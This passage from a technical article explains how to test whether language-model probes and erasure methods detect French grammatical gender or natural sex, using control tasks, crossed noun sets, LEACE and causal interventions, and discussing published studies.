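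The main weakness of this control is that a model may carry information from "Claire" into the vectors of all later words, whether or not they refer to her. "Claire connaît la victime" (Claire knows the victim) can test for this because Claire is not the victim. If "victime" still scores as more female there than in "Paul connaît la victime", at least part of the effect comes from having a woman's name nearby.

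### What each explanation predicts

The table gives the results to expect if French noun vectors contain only class, only sex, both, or only the ending. For Danish, the columns refer to the Danish vectors. The table assumes groups of equal size and endings that don't correlate with sex, so guessing gives 50 per cent. "Sex" means sex association for things and referent sex for people.

| Control | What to measure | Class only | Sex only | Both | Ending only |
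|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on agreeing nouns, test on dissociating ones | Label for "la cravate" | F | M | F or M, depending on which signal is stronger | The label its ending suggests |
| Train on a crossed set | Accuracy on sex for new nouns | 50% | High | High | 50% |
| Train on sex in English, Turkish or Finnish | What the scores of French nouns for things follow | Class, if the two directions overlap | Sex association | Sex association, plus class if the directions overlap | Nothing consistent |
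| Compare "Sonne" with "soleil" and "lune" with "Mond" | Average of feminine minus masculine | Positive | Zero | Positive | Depends on the endings |
| Use Danish | Accuracy on sex for people | 50% | High | High | 50% |
| Hold the ending constant | Accuracy on class | High | 50% | High | 50% |
| Remove agreement from the sentence | Accuracy on class | High if the noun stores it | 50% | High if the noun stores it | As good as the endings allow |
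| Keep "victime", change the person | Change in score | None | Yes | Yes | None |

The crossed set and the constant ending together separate all four explanations, which no single row does. If the vectors contain only class, a probe for sex fails on the crossed set and a probe for class succeeds when the ending is constant. If they contain only sex, the sex probe succeeds and the class probe fails. Both probes succeed if the vectors contain both properties, and both fail if the vectors contain only the ending.

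A capable language model almost certainly represents both grammatical gender and natural sex, because writing correct French requires both. It is therefore more useful to ask how much weight a particular probe gives to each, which requires looking at the probe's scores as well as its labels.

### Random labels and untrained models

A probe may also do well because it has memorised its training words. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They probed an early English model, ELMo, for parts of speech such as noun and verb. For the control task, they assigned each word a random part of speech and used the same one wherever the word occurred. A probe can learn these labels only by recognising the individual words. Their measure, selectivity, is the accuracy on the real task minus that on the control task.

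| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The linear and neural network probes are almost equally accurate on the real labels, but the neural network could learn almost any labelling. This is a good reason to prefer a linear probe for gender, especially with a short list of nouns.

Selectivity is much less useful for telling whether the probe reads class or sex. In French, a probe for sex can have high selectivity while reading only class, although Barez and colleagues write that high selectivity indicates that the representation genuinely encodes the target property. Suppose class and sex agree for 97.5 per cent of the nouns in a list, as in the earlier example with r = 0.95, and a probe for sex reads only class. It scores 97.5 per cent on held-out nouns. On random labels it scores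 50 per cent, because it can't have memorised nouns it has never seen. Its selectivity is therefore 47.5 points, although it has no information about sex.

A better control keeps the link between class and sex and randomises everything else. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses this approach for a different confound. Its probes predict success from a model's internal states, but they could do this just by detecting a state's position, because success is more common at some positions. One of its controls therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position, so each position's success rate stays the same. All 50 probes at the main layers outperform this control.

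For French nouns, the researcher would shuffle the sex labels separately within the feminine and masculine nouns. In the same list, 97.5 per cent of feminine nouns still have the label "female" after the shuffle, so a probe that reads only grammatical gender scores 97.5 per cent with both real and shuffled labels. Its selectivity is now zero, as it should be. But even a perfect probe for sex would gain only 2.5 points over this control, compared with 50 on a crossed set, because the list has so few nouns whose gender and sex differ.

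Random labels have other limits. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a control task gives "love" the same label whether it is a noun or a verb. The same problem arises with "victime", which can refer to a man in one sentence and a woman in another, so a control for referent sex should shuffle the labels among sentences with the same noun. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on a control task dropped substantially when the model had random weights, so a low score on random labels can be due to the vectors as well as the probe.

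Researchers also use untrained models as a baseline. Hewitt and Liang tested a version of ELMo with trained word vectors but untrained layers for combining context. A linear probe still identified 96.3 per cent of the parts of speech, less than a percentage point below its score on the first layer of the trained model.

Even a fully untrained model gives each word piece its own fixed vector, so a probe for French could learn that "ité" goes with feminine nouns. It could also pick up traces of "la" that the untrained layers pass along. The probe's accuracy on the untrained model is therefore a rough estimate of how much spelling and nearby articles can explain. Any accuracy above that level reflects what the model learned in training, which could be grammatical gender or natural sex.

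### One experiment from start to finish

Suppose a researcher has trained a linear probe for sex on French nouns for people, such as "infirmières" and "infirmiers", in sentences like "Voici les infirmières" (Here are the nurses). The probe is very accurate on held-out nouns of this kind. To test whether it detects sex or grammatical gender, the researcher chooses ten feminine nouns of fixed gender, including "victime", "personne" and "recrue" (recruit), and ten masculine ones, including "individu", "tyran" and "génie". A search of a large text collection shows which of these nouns writers rarely use with the other gender.

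Each noun then appears in sentences about women and about men:

- Claire et Anne sont les victimes. (Claire and Anne are the victims.)
- Paul et Marc sont les victimes. (Paul and Marc are the victims.)

The plural "les" hides the class, nothing else agrees with the noun, and the names come first, so models that read from left to right can use them. The researcher repeats this with 20 pairs of women's names and 20 pairs of men's names, takes the noun's vector from a layer chosen in advance, and averages the probe's scores for each noun and sex. A positive score means "female". The averages might look like this:

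| | Said of women | Said of men |
|---|---|---|
| Feminine nouns | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| Masculine nouns | −1.4 | −2.6 |

The probe labels every feminine noun female and every masculine noun male, so its accuracy on referent sex is 50 per cent. But its scores also depend on sex, falling by 1.2 for both kinds of noun when the referents are men instead of women. In the earlier formula, where a noun's score is ag + bs + c, the constant c is 0.2 and the weights are a = 2.2 for grammatical gender and b = 0.6 for sex, so grammatical gender counts almost four times as much.

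The weight b may reflect the names rather than the people the noun refers to. To test this, the researcher runs the same nouns through sentences such as "Claire et Anne connaissent les victimes" (Claire and Anne know the victims). If b is 0.5 there, at most 0.1 of the original 0.6 concerns the victims. The weight a may also reflect the noun's ending rather than its gender, because feminine nouns tend to have feminine endings. Adding a third term to the formula, for how often other nouns with the same ending are feminine, would help to separate the effect of gender from that of the ending.

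A second probe can then show whether the vectors contain referent sex in a form that the original probe mostly missed. The researcher trains it to predict the sex of the people in the sentences about Claire, Paul and the others. In each of five rounds, two feminine nouns, two masculine nouns and some of the names are held out for testing. *Lost in Translation?* (2026), a study of how noun gender changed from Latin to Occitan, similarly keeps all spellings of a noun together, so that a classifier is never tested on one spelling after training on another. If the second probe is accurate on new nouns and new names, the vectors contain the sex of the people named in the sentence. The "connaissent" sentences again show whether that information is specific to the victims.

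### Fitting both labels at once

The weights a and b come from fitting both labels at the same time. This is also possible with an ordinary list of nouns, as long as it contains some dissociating ones. The researcher finds the values of a, b and c that minimise the squared errors in

score = ag + bs + c

over all the nouns. The weight b then measures the effect of sex among nouns of the same class. The method can also estimate separate directions for class and sex, by fitting the same formula to each entry of the nouns' vectors. Kumar and colleagues' result is a reason to do this instead of trusting a probe fitted to one label.

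The cost is precision. If g and s are both balanced and have correlation r, the variance of the estimate of b is

σ² / (n(1 − r²))

where n is the number of nouns and σ² is the variance of whatever the formula doesn't explain. Compared with a crossed set, where r is zero, the correlation inflates the variance by a factor of 1/(1 − r²). The factor is only 1.3 at r = 0.5, but it is about 10 at r = 0.95 and 50 at r = 0.99, and at r = 1 it is infinite. A list of 1,000 nouns with r = 0.95 therefore gives an estimate about as precise as a crossed set of 98.

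The formula also assumes that the effects of class and sex add up. McCurdy and Serbetçi found that the topic of a noun mattered more for feminine nouns than for masculine ones, which suggests that this assumption may be wrong. A researcher can check it with a crossed set. In the table of invented scores, replacing women with men lowers the score by 1.2 in both rows. If the two drops differed, the researcher would have to report the effect of sex separately for each class.

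### How many nouns are enough

The sample size for generalising to other nouns is the number of nouns tested, not the number of sentences. Testing 20 nouns in a thousand sentences makes each noun's score more precise, but the sample size is still 20.

Suppose that a probe labels 15 of 20 dissociating nouns by sex. The probability that a guessing probe would get at least 15 right is the number of ways to choose 15 or more nouns out of 20, divided by all possible patterns of answers:

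21,700 / 1,048,576 = 0.021

Getting 15 out of 20 correct is reasonable evidence, but 14 would give p = 0.058. A score well below chance is also informative, because each wrong answer about a dissociating noun's sex matches its grammatical gender. A researcher who would report a score in either direction should double the p-value, which gives about 0.04 for 15 out of 20.

A test with 20 nouns also misses many real effects. A probe that labels 70 per cent of all such nouns by sex has only a 42 per cent chance of getting 15 or more right. With 80 nouns, 50 correct answers would be about as strong evidence as 15 out of 20, and the same probe would get at least 50 right more than nine times in ten.

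Finding 80 good nouns is hard. The OQLF's list of French nouns with fixed gender has about thirty, and usage varies for some of them. The Spanish texts in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Measure Gender Representation Bias* contained only five such nouns: "persona", "miembro", "gente" (people), "víctima" and "individuo". *Automatically Identifying Gender Issues in Machine Translation using Perturbations* (2020) describes an attempt to filter out nouns like "victime" automatically. It found no comprehensive dictionary that marked them, and no closed list can exist while usage is changing, so people had to filter them out by hand.

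Nouns with a sex association are more numerous, but someone has to judge the association. Saeed and colleagues started from nouns they had found themselves, had four language models suggest more, and kept 40 per language. They accepted a noun if at least three of five annotators agreed on a stereotype opposite to its grammatical gender. This criterion is lenient, because half of all nouns would pass if annotators guessed between "male" and "female". Ratings on a scale would be better, because the researcher could use them in place of s = ±1. Preferably, the raters would judge English translations, so that the French gender can't influence them.

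Combining languages adds fewer independent nouns than it seems to. French "victime", Spanish "víctima" and Italian "vittima" come from the same Latin word and are all feminine, so together they provide little more evidence than one noun would.

### Invented nouns

Invented nouns avoid the shortage and also remove the ending as a cue. Sukumaran and colleagues made 20 of them for their French study, each the average of a feminine and a masculine noun with similar meanings. Their models treated each word as a single unit, so they could not infer a new noun's class from its spelling.

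Before any training, ten of the nouns leaned towards feminine agreement and ten towards masculine. Sukumaran and colleagues then taught the models each noun as feminine and as masculine in separate trials, using one to ten sentences, and tested it with a kind of agreement that those sentences had not used. The table shows how often one of the two models, an LSTM (an older type of network), chose the right form after a single sentence.

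| Agreement in the training sentence | Agreement in the test | Taught as feminine | Taught as masculine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article ("le" or "la") | Adjective | 82.4% | 96.5% |
| Article ("le" or "la") | Participle | 90.6% | 97.5% |
| Adjective, after "l'" | "lequel" or "laquelle" (which) | 94.3% | 94.9% |
| Participle, after "l'" | "lequel" or "laquelle" (which) | 95.6% | 92.5% |

For comparison, the LSTM was right about 96.4 per cent of the time with real nouns. The other model, a small transformer, learned more slowly, but after five sentences with an article it reached 88.6 per cent accuracy for feminine nouns and 98.0 per cent for masculine ones. The vectors of the new nouns also moved in the expected direction along the line between the two original nouns. Because the same noun started from the same vector in both trials, neither its meaning nor its ending can explain the difference.

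Endings do affect people's choices. In a similar test, 25 native French speakers chose the right form for about 78 per cent of invented nouns with ambiguous endings and 91 per cent of those with typical ones, even though a sentence showing the gender stayed on the screen.

All the nouns in the study named things without an obvious sex association, so the study isolates class but can't compare it with sex. A researcher could extend it by teaching both properties. One sentence would set the class with "le" or "la". Others would link the noun with men or women without revealing its class, as in "les hommes portent leur [noun]" (men wear their [noun]), where "leur" is the same for both classes. Every invented noun could then have all four combinations of class and sex association, which would make a fully crossed set of almost any size. Applying an existing probe for sex to the four versions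 would show which property affects its score.

It isn't known whether a few sentences are enough to teach a model to link an invented noun with men or women. The strength of each signal would also depend on the number of sentences and how far each one moves the vector. Sukumaran and colleagues attribute the transformer's slower learning to the second factor. Tests with invented nouns could therefore show whether a probe responds to class, sex or both, but measuring how much each contributes in practice would still require real nouns.

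## Removing one signal and testing the other

A probe's accuracy doesn't show whether the model uses the noun class or sex that the probe found, for example to choose "blanche" after "la table" or "elle" after "Claire". A researcher can test this by removing one of the two from the vectors, letting the model finish its computation, and checking which predictions change. If removing noun class stops the model from making adjectives agree with "table", but the model still uses "elle" for Claire and "il" for Paul, it represents noun class and sex at least partly separately.

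### How to erase a direction

The simplest method is projection. If d is a gender direction of length 1, the new vector is

h' = h − (h·d)d

Here h·d is the vector's position along d. The formula sets that position to zero and changes nothing at right angles to d. In the vector model, where a stands for noun class and b for sex, "la mère" is a + b and "la masculinité" is a − b. If d runs along a, projection leaves b and −b, which represent only sex.

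One projection is often not enough, as Omrani Sabbaghi and Caliskan found with static vectors. They repeated the step with a new classifier each time, a method called iterative nullspace projection (INLP). *GRADIEND* (2025) describes INLP as a post-processing method for reducing gender bias. Each round removes a whole dimension, including anything else the model stored there.

LEACE, a later method by Belrose and colleagues, needs only one step. Let μ be the average of all the vectors and δ the average feminine vector minus the average masculine one. Let u be the direction that linear discriminant analysis finds, scaled so that u·δ = 1. Then

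h' = h − ((h − μ)·u)δ

The formula measures how feminine a vector is along u and subtracts that much of δ. Afterwards the two classes have the same average vector, and no linear probe can get a lower average penalty on these nouns than one that ignores the vectors. Among linear methods with this guarantee, LEACE changes the vectors least. A nonlinear classifier may still detect the class.

### Why the choice of nouns matters

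All these methods remove whatever predicts the label, so an eraser for noun class can also remove sex. Suppose a researcher fits one to nouns for people, with the correlation r = 0.95 from the earlier example. The difference of averages then runs along a + rb. Projecting it out sets this combination to zero, so whatever remains of a equals −r times whatever remains of b. If we write b' for what remains of b, the two nouns become:

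- la mère: (1 − r)b' = 0.05b'
- la masculinité: −(1 + r)b' = −1.95b'

"La mère" and the other ordinary nouns have lost almost all their information about sex. A researcher who tested only these nouns would conclude that the model doesn't distinguish sex from class, even though a and b are at right angles.

After LEACE removes class, the output of any linear probe on the new vectors is uncorrelated with class on that list. It can therefore explain at most 1 − r² of the variation in sex, or about 10 per cent, where r is the correlation between class and sex.

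The nouns used to fit the eraser should therefore be balanced for the property meant to survive. To erase grammatical gender, the researcher can use nouns for things, if their sex associations are balanced. To erase sex, the researcher can use a crossed noun set, or nouns of fixed gender such as "victime" in sentences about men and women.

### The two-way test

In the full test, the researcher erases class and checks whether the model can still use sex, then erases sex instead and checks whether it can still use class. The erasure should cover every word of the sentence, because later layers could otherwise recover the class of "table" from "la".

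The table shows what to expect if a French model represents the two separately.

| Prompt | Correct continuation | Class erased | Sex erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| La table est (The table is) | "blanche", not "blanc" | Fails | Survives |
| La table est solide, mais (The table is sturdy, but) | "elle", not "il" | Fails | Survives |
| Claire a accepté, parce qu' (Claire accepted, because) | "elle", not "il" | Survives | Fails |
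| Paul est la victime. Ses enfants pleurent leur (Paul is the victim. His children mourn their) | "père", not "mère" | Survives | Fails |

The last prompt is needed because pronouns for people don't reliably show whether the model represents their sex. A model might first turn "Claire is a woman" into "use feminine forms" and then choose "elle" the same way it does for a table. Erasing class could then make it choose the wrong pronoun even if it still represented Claire as a woman. The last prompt avoids this problem because "leur" is the same before "père" and "mère", so the model can't use agreement to choose between them.

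If both erasures spoil all four predictions, the model may use one signal for both purposes, or the erasures may have damaged the model generally. Erasing random directions and measuring how well the model predicts unrelated text would help distinguish these explanations. If the model still predicts agreement correctly after class is erased, the erasure missed the signal, so correct predictions about sex are only weak evidence that the two signals are separate.

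No published study appears to have run the whole test in a language with noun classes, though several have run parts of it.

### Erasing class in Spanish and French

Xiao and Li (June 2026) came closest. They estimated the class direction for their Spanish and French nouns once from fixed templates and once from Wikipedia sentences. They studied BETO for Spanish, CamemBERT for French, and the multilingual mBERT and XLM-R for both.

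After projecting out the direction, they measured two gaps. One was between masculine and feminine nouns for things, which should disappear. The other was between the two forms of occupation nouns, such as "acteur" and "actrice", which they wanted to keep. Their scores are

R = 1 − (noun gap after / noun gap before)

P = occupation gap after / occupation gap before

and the overall trade-off score is the harmonic mean, 2RP/(R + P). The table gives averages over models, languages and contexts.

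| How they estimated the direction | R (nouns for things) | P (occupations) | Trade-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages | 0.930 | 0.821 | 0.870 |
| Widest-gap classifier | 0.767 | 0.795 | 0.771 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.442 | 0.869 | 0.578 |

It is unclear which direction they measured the gaps along. Their formulas use the direction they had just removed, but every vector has position zero along that direction, so R would be exactly 1 and P exactly 0 for all three methods. The published scores rule this out. Their definition of R refers instead to a "semantic gender direction", which is more plausible, and the released code should show which direction they used.

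Even with a semantic direction, R is biased towards the difference of averages, because removing that difference closes the gap by construction. This also helps explain why down-weighting nouns with a sex association did not improve the results. A weighted average differs from the plain average that R depends on, so weighting is likely to lower R even if it isolates class well. In CamemBERT with templates, weighting by the mean lowered R from 0.989 to 0.900 and raised P from 0.784 to 0.851.

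Xiao and Li also conclude that templates give a purer class direction than Wikipedia sentences, but their results show little difference between the two. Without weighting, templates had the higher R in all six combinations of model and language, by at most 0.016. Wikipedia had the higher trade-off score in three of the six, and the averages were 0.882 for templates and 0.876 for Wikipedia.

The occupation score is the hardest to interpret, because "acteur" and "actrice" differ in class, sex and ending. If the vector model is right, and the removed direction runs exactly along a, then

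P = |b|² / (|a|² + |b|²)

A score of 0.82 would mean that the squared length of the sex signal is about 4.6 times that of the class signal, close to the ratio of five estimated from the Italian static vectors. But P would also be high if the vectors encoded the class of "actrice" along different directions from the class of "table". Removing one would then leave the other in place, and the surviving gap would be partly grammatical.

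A high P is also not always desirable, since removing class completely should shrink the gap between two nouns that differ in class. The trade-off score can therefore be higher when removal is incomplete. With the earlier values of |a|² = 4 and |b|² = 1, complete removal gives R = 1 and P = 0.2, for a score of 0.33. Removing only 60 per cent of the class signal gives R = 0.6 and P = 0.52, for a score of 0.56.

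Dissociating nouns would be more informative than occupation pairs. After the removal, "la table" should be neutral and "la masculinité" should be on the male side. If "la masculinité" were also neutral, the projection may have removed sex association along with grammatical gender, or the vectors may never have encoded it. Xiao and Li also ran only one half of the test, and they measured the removal's effect on the vectors but not on the models' writing.

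### Changing the noun in the sentence

A researcher can also edit the text instead of the vectors. Amini, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax*, wrote a program that replaces a Spanish noun with its counterpart of the other gender and changes the words that agree with it to match. "El programador talentoso" (the talented programmer) becomes "la programadora talentosa". A native speaker checked a sample of the gender changes and judged 76 per cent of them correct.

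The swap that Amini and colleagues describe as an intervention on grammatical gender also changes sex. "La mujer dio a luz a 6 bebés" (The woman gave birth to 6 babies) becomes "El hombre dio a luz a 6 bebés", which is about a man. They used only nouns for people and animals, because a noun like "puente" (bridge) has just one gender and no counterpart. The swap breaks the link between the noun and the rest of the sentence, since men don't give birth, but the noun's grammatical gender is still linked to its sex.

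In the vector model, swapping masculine for feminine adds 2(a + b), plus any effect of the ending. The average of this difference over many sentences helps predict what a model will do. When Amini and colleagues added or subtracted it in XLM-R instead of changing the text, the model's predictions for the hidden noun moved closer to those after a real swap, with their measure of divergence falling from 3.75 to 1.53. This shows that the model uses the mixture, but it doesn't show how much the model uses each part.

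The same problem affects their results for adjectives. XLM-R gave "hermoso" or "hermosa" (beautiful) a higher probability with feminine nouns and "racional" (rational) a higher probability with masculine ones. Since the swap turned men into women, a stereotype about women could explain this, so it is not evidence that a feminine noun for a thing, such as "mesa" (table), makes "hermosa" more likely.

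Amini and colleagues also tested ordinary probes for the noun's gender. Probes that used a single vector for the whole sentence were over 90 per cent accurate on the original text, but only around 60 per cent when the test set also contained the swapped sentences. Amini and colleagues conclude that the probes had relied on associations in the context, such as the one between giving birth and women.

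An imbalance in the training data could be a simpler explanation for some of the drop. In the larger of the two text collections, 84 per cent of the nouns available for training were masculine. A probe that always predicted "masculine" would score about 84 per cent on similar text, but 50 per cent once every sentence appeared in both a masculine and a feminine version.

Other swaps would separate the two properties. Replacing "la persona" with "el individuo" changes the grammatical gender but not the person described. In a sentence about "la víctima", replacing "Pablo" with "Clara" changes the person's sex and leaves the noun as it was. Amini and colleagues' program could correct the articles and adjectives, but a person would have to choose the nouns.

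### Switching off parts of a French network

In *Sparse Encoding of Grammatical Gender in LSTM Language Models*, Sukumaran, Houghton and Kazanina (2025) looked for the parts of a network that carry noun class. They trained eight LSTMs, each with 1,300 units, on French Wikipedia. They then switched off one unit at a time and tested agreement in sentences such as "la robe avec le sac est bleue" (the dress with the bag is blue), where the masculine "sac" comes between the feminine noun and its adjective.

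In each network, one to five units strongly affected accuracy. Switching off a single one lowered accuracy by more than 40 per cent in some sentences with an interfering noun. The same units affected adjectives and participles, so they probably carry noun class in general, not just the form of one type of word. They became active at the noun and stayed active until the word that had to agree with it.

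The damage was much greater for feminine nouns than for masculine ones. Sukumaran and colleagues suggest that the networks treat masculine as the default and need a specific signal only for feminine. In the two-way test, a model without class information may therefore write masculine forms everywhere. It would be right about every masculine noun and wrong about every feminine one, so its average accuracy would be about 50 per cent, the same as guessing. Researchers should therefore report accuracy for masculine and feminine nouns separately. They should do the same for people, since a model that has lost information about the sex of Paul and Claire may write "il" for both.

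The example sentences are about things such as dresses and bags, so the experiment covers only half of the test. Nobody has checked whether the networks could still distinguish men from women with these units switched off. The networks are also small and of an older type. Sukumaran and colleagues leave open whether transformers, the type used in current language models, have similar units.

### German articles and the limits of a single class signal

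Erasing noun class assumes that a model has a general signal for it. *Understanding or Memorizing?* (Drechsel, Bytyqi and Herbold, 2026) tests this for the German words for "the", which depend on gender and case. "Der" comes before a masculine subject ("der Tisch", the table) and before a feminine noun in the dative ("mit der Lampe", with the lamp). A model could derive the article from the noun's gender and case, or it could learn separate associations between articles and contexts.

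Researchers applied the method of *GRADIEND*, which finds a change to the model's weights that makes one word more likely and another less likely. They trained each change on a single contrast, such as "der" versus "die" for masculine and feminine subjects. They also trained it to leave all other combinations of gender and case alone. If the model relied on rules, the change should have affected only the chosen combination or ones related to it by gender or case.

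The changes often spread beyond the gender and case they were trained on. In one German model, a change trained to replace "der" with "die" for feminine nouns in the genitive raised the probability of "die" by 1.85 percentage points in that case, 1.40 points for feminine nouns in the dative, and 0.66 points for masculine subjects, where "die" has the wrong gender. The effects are small because Drechsel and colleagues kept the changes weak enough to preserve at least 99 per cent of the model's general performance. They conclude that the models rely at least partly on memorised associations. The largest of the six models, a Llama with 3.2 billion parameters, showed less of this spread.

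They also compared the 1,000 weights that each change affected most. Changes that swapped the same two articles shared 75 to 90 per cent of these weights on average, compared with 39 per cent for changes involving different articles. This overlap is weaker evidence of memorisation, because two changes that both make "die" more likely may have to alter the same final steps even in a model that follows rules.

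If a model stores noun class partly as associations with particular words, a single direction will not capture all of it. Erasing that direction might stop the model from choosing "die" correctly but leave its use of "dem" intact. A test of agreement in German should therefore cover several grammatical cases, as well as adjectives and pronouns.

Drechsel and colleagues did not test sex, although their table of articles labels the three genders "male", "neutral" and "female". Their sentences came from Wikipedia and included nouns for both people and things, so a change that replaces "der" with "die" might also alter what the model infers about a person.

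### Separating two kinds of sex in English

English has no noun classes to erase, but researchers have tried to separate two of the properties that make up natural sex. One is lexical sex, as in "woman", which they usually call "factual gender", and the other is the stereotype attached to a word like "nurse".

Limisiewicz and Mareček (2022), in *Don't Forget About Pronouns*, wanted to remove gender stereotypes from a model's vectors without losing factual gender information. They fitted a probe that rotates the vectors so that each kind of information depends on as few dimensions as possible, then set the stereotype dimensions to zero. A second version kept any dimension that mattered more for factual gender than for stereotype.

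They measured a noun's effect by comparing how strongly a model favoured "he" over "she" with the noun visible and with it hidden. The table gives the average squared effect after they edited only the top layer. The effect should fall for 104 professions and stay high for 26 nouns like "king" and "girl".

| Model | Nouns | Before | Stereotype removed | Removed, sparing factual gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
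| BERT base | Professions | 0.504 | 0.136 | 0.184 |
| BERT base | Gendered nouns | 6.177 | 2.914 | 3.780 |
| BERT large | Professions | 0.099 | 0.051 | 0.057 |
| BERT large | Gendered nouns | 1.363 | 0.701 | 1.156 |
| ELECTRA | Professions | 0.367 | 0.124 | 0.186 |
| ELECTRA | Gendered nouns | 1.360 | 0.100 | 0.901 |

In ELECTRA, a small early model, removing the stereotype signal weakened the factual gender signal in words like "king" by 93 per cent, but the stereotype signal itself by only 66 per cent. Sparing the dimensions for factual gender limited the loss of factual gender to 34 per cent, but the stereotype then fell by only 49 per cent. If Limisiewicz and Mareček had measured only the professions, the method that did not spare those dimensions would have looked better in all three models.

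In *GKnow*, Veloso and Schütze (2026) looked for circuits in two larger models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-7B. A circuit here is the smallest set of connections inside a model that reproduces at least 80 per cent of the model's behaviour on a task. In some tasks the model had to choose a pronoun to continue a sentence such as "The sister is nice, isn't" or "The nurse is nice, isn't". In others it had to answer "male" or "female". They then ran each task with the circuits found for the others.

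The circuits for facts and stereotypes were largely interchangeable. In Llama, the pronoun circuit for stereotyped nouns recovered 87 per cent of the model's behaviour on nouns like "sister", almost as much as the circuit found for those nouns (88 per cent). The circuit for nouns like "sister" recovered 75 per cent of the behaviour on stereotyped nouns, compared with 89 per cent for the stereotype circuit.

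Veloso and Schütze also switched off the 50 neurons that contributed most to stereotyped answers. The table gives the average probability of the expected answer as a percentage.

| Model | Stereotyped prompts, before | After | Factual prompts, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.7 | 47.0 | 91.5 | 79.9 |
| OLMo-7B | 63.7 | 56.3 | 90.1 | 82.8 |

In OLMo, the intervention reduced factual knowledge as much as stereotype, by about seven points each. In Llama, it reduced stereotype more, but the model also got about one in ten factual prompts wrong, having made no such errors before. Veloso and Schütze conclude that stereotype and factual knowledge are severely entangled and that switching off neurons is an unreliable way to remove bias.

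This matters for French as well, because natural sex may be more than one signal. An eraser fitted to "père" and "mère" to remove lexical sex might also weaken the association between "barbe" (beard) and men. If both disappear together, the reason may be a connection between lexical sex and sex association that doesn't involve noun class.

The overlap may be smaller than it looks, because the tasks also share their answers. Circuits for choosing a pronoun recovered 85 per cent of the behaviour on pronoun tasks on average, but only 46 per cent on tasks with the answers "male" and "female", so they depend heavily on the word the model has to produce. Veloso and Schütze found a neuron in the last layer of OLMo that is important for several of the tasks. It directly affects the probability of words such as "she", "her" and "woman". A model could depend on this neuron for both "sister" and "nurse"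 even if earlier layers represented the definition of "sister" and the stereotype about "nurse" quite differently.

In French, unlike in English, a neuron that makes "elle" more likely could serve both grammatical gender and sex. It would help the model choose the pronoun for Claire, for "la table" and for "la victime", even when the victim is a man. Switching it off would disrupt all three, so grammatical gender and sex would look inseparable even if the model had kept them separate until its last layer. To find out whether it had, researchers would have to erase one of them in an earlier layer, before the model selects a pronoun, and test the other.
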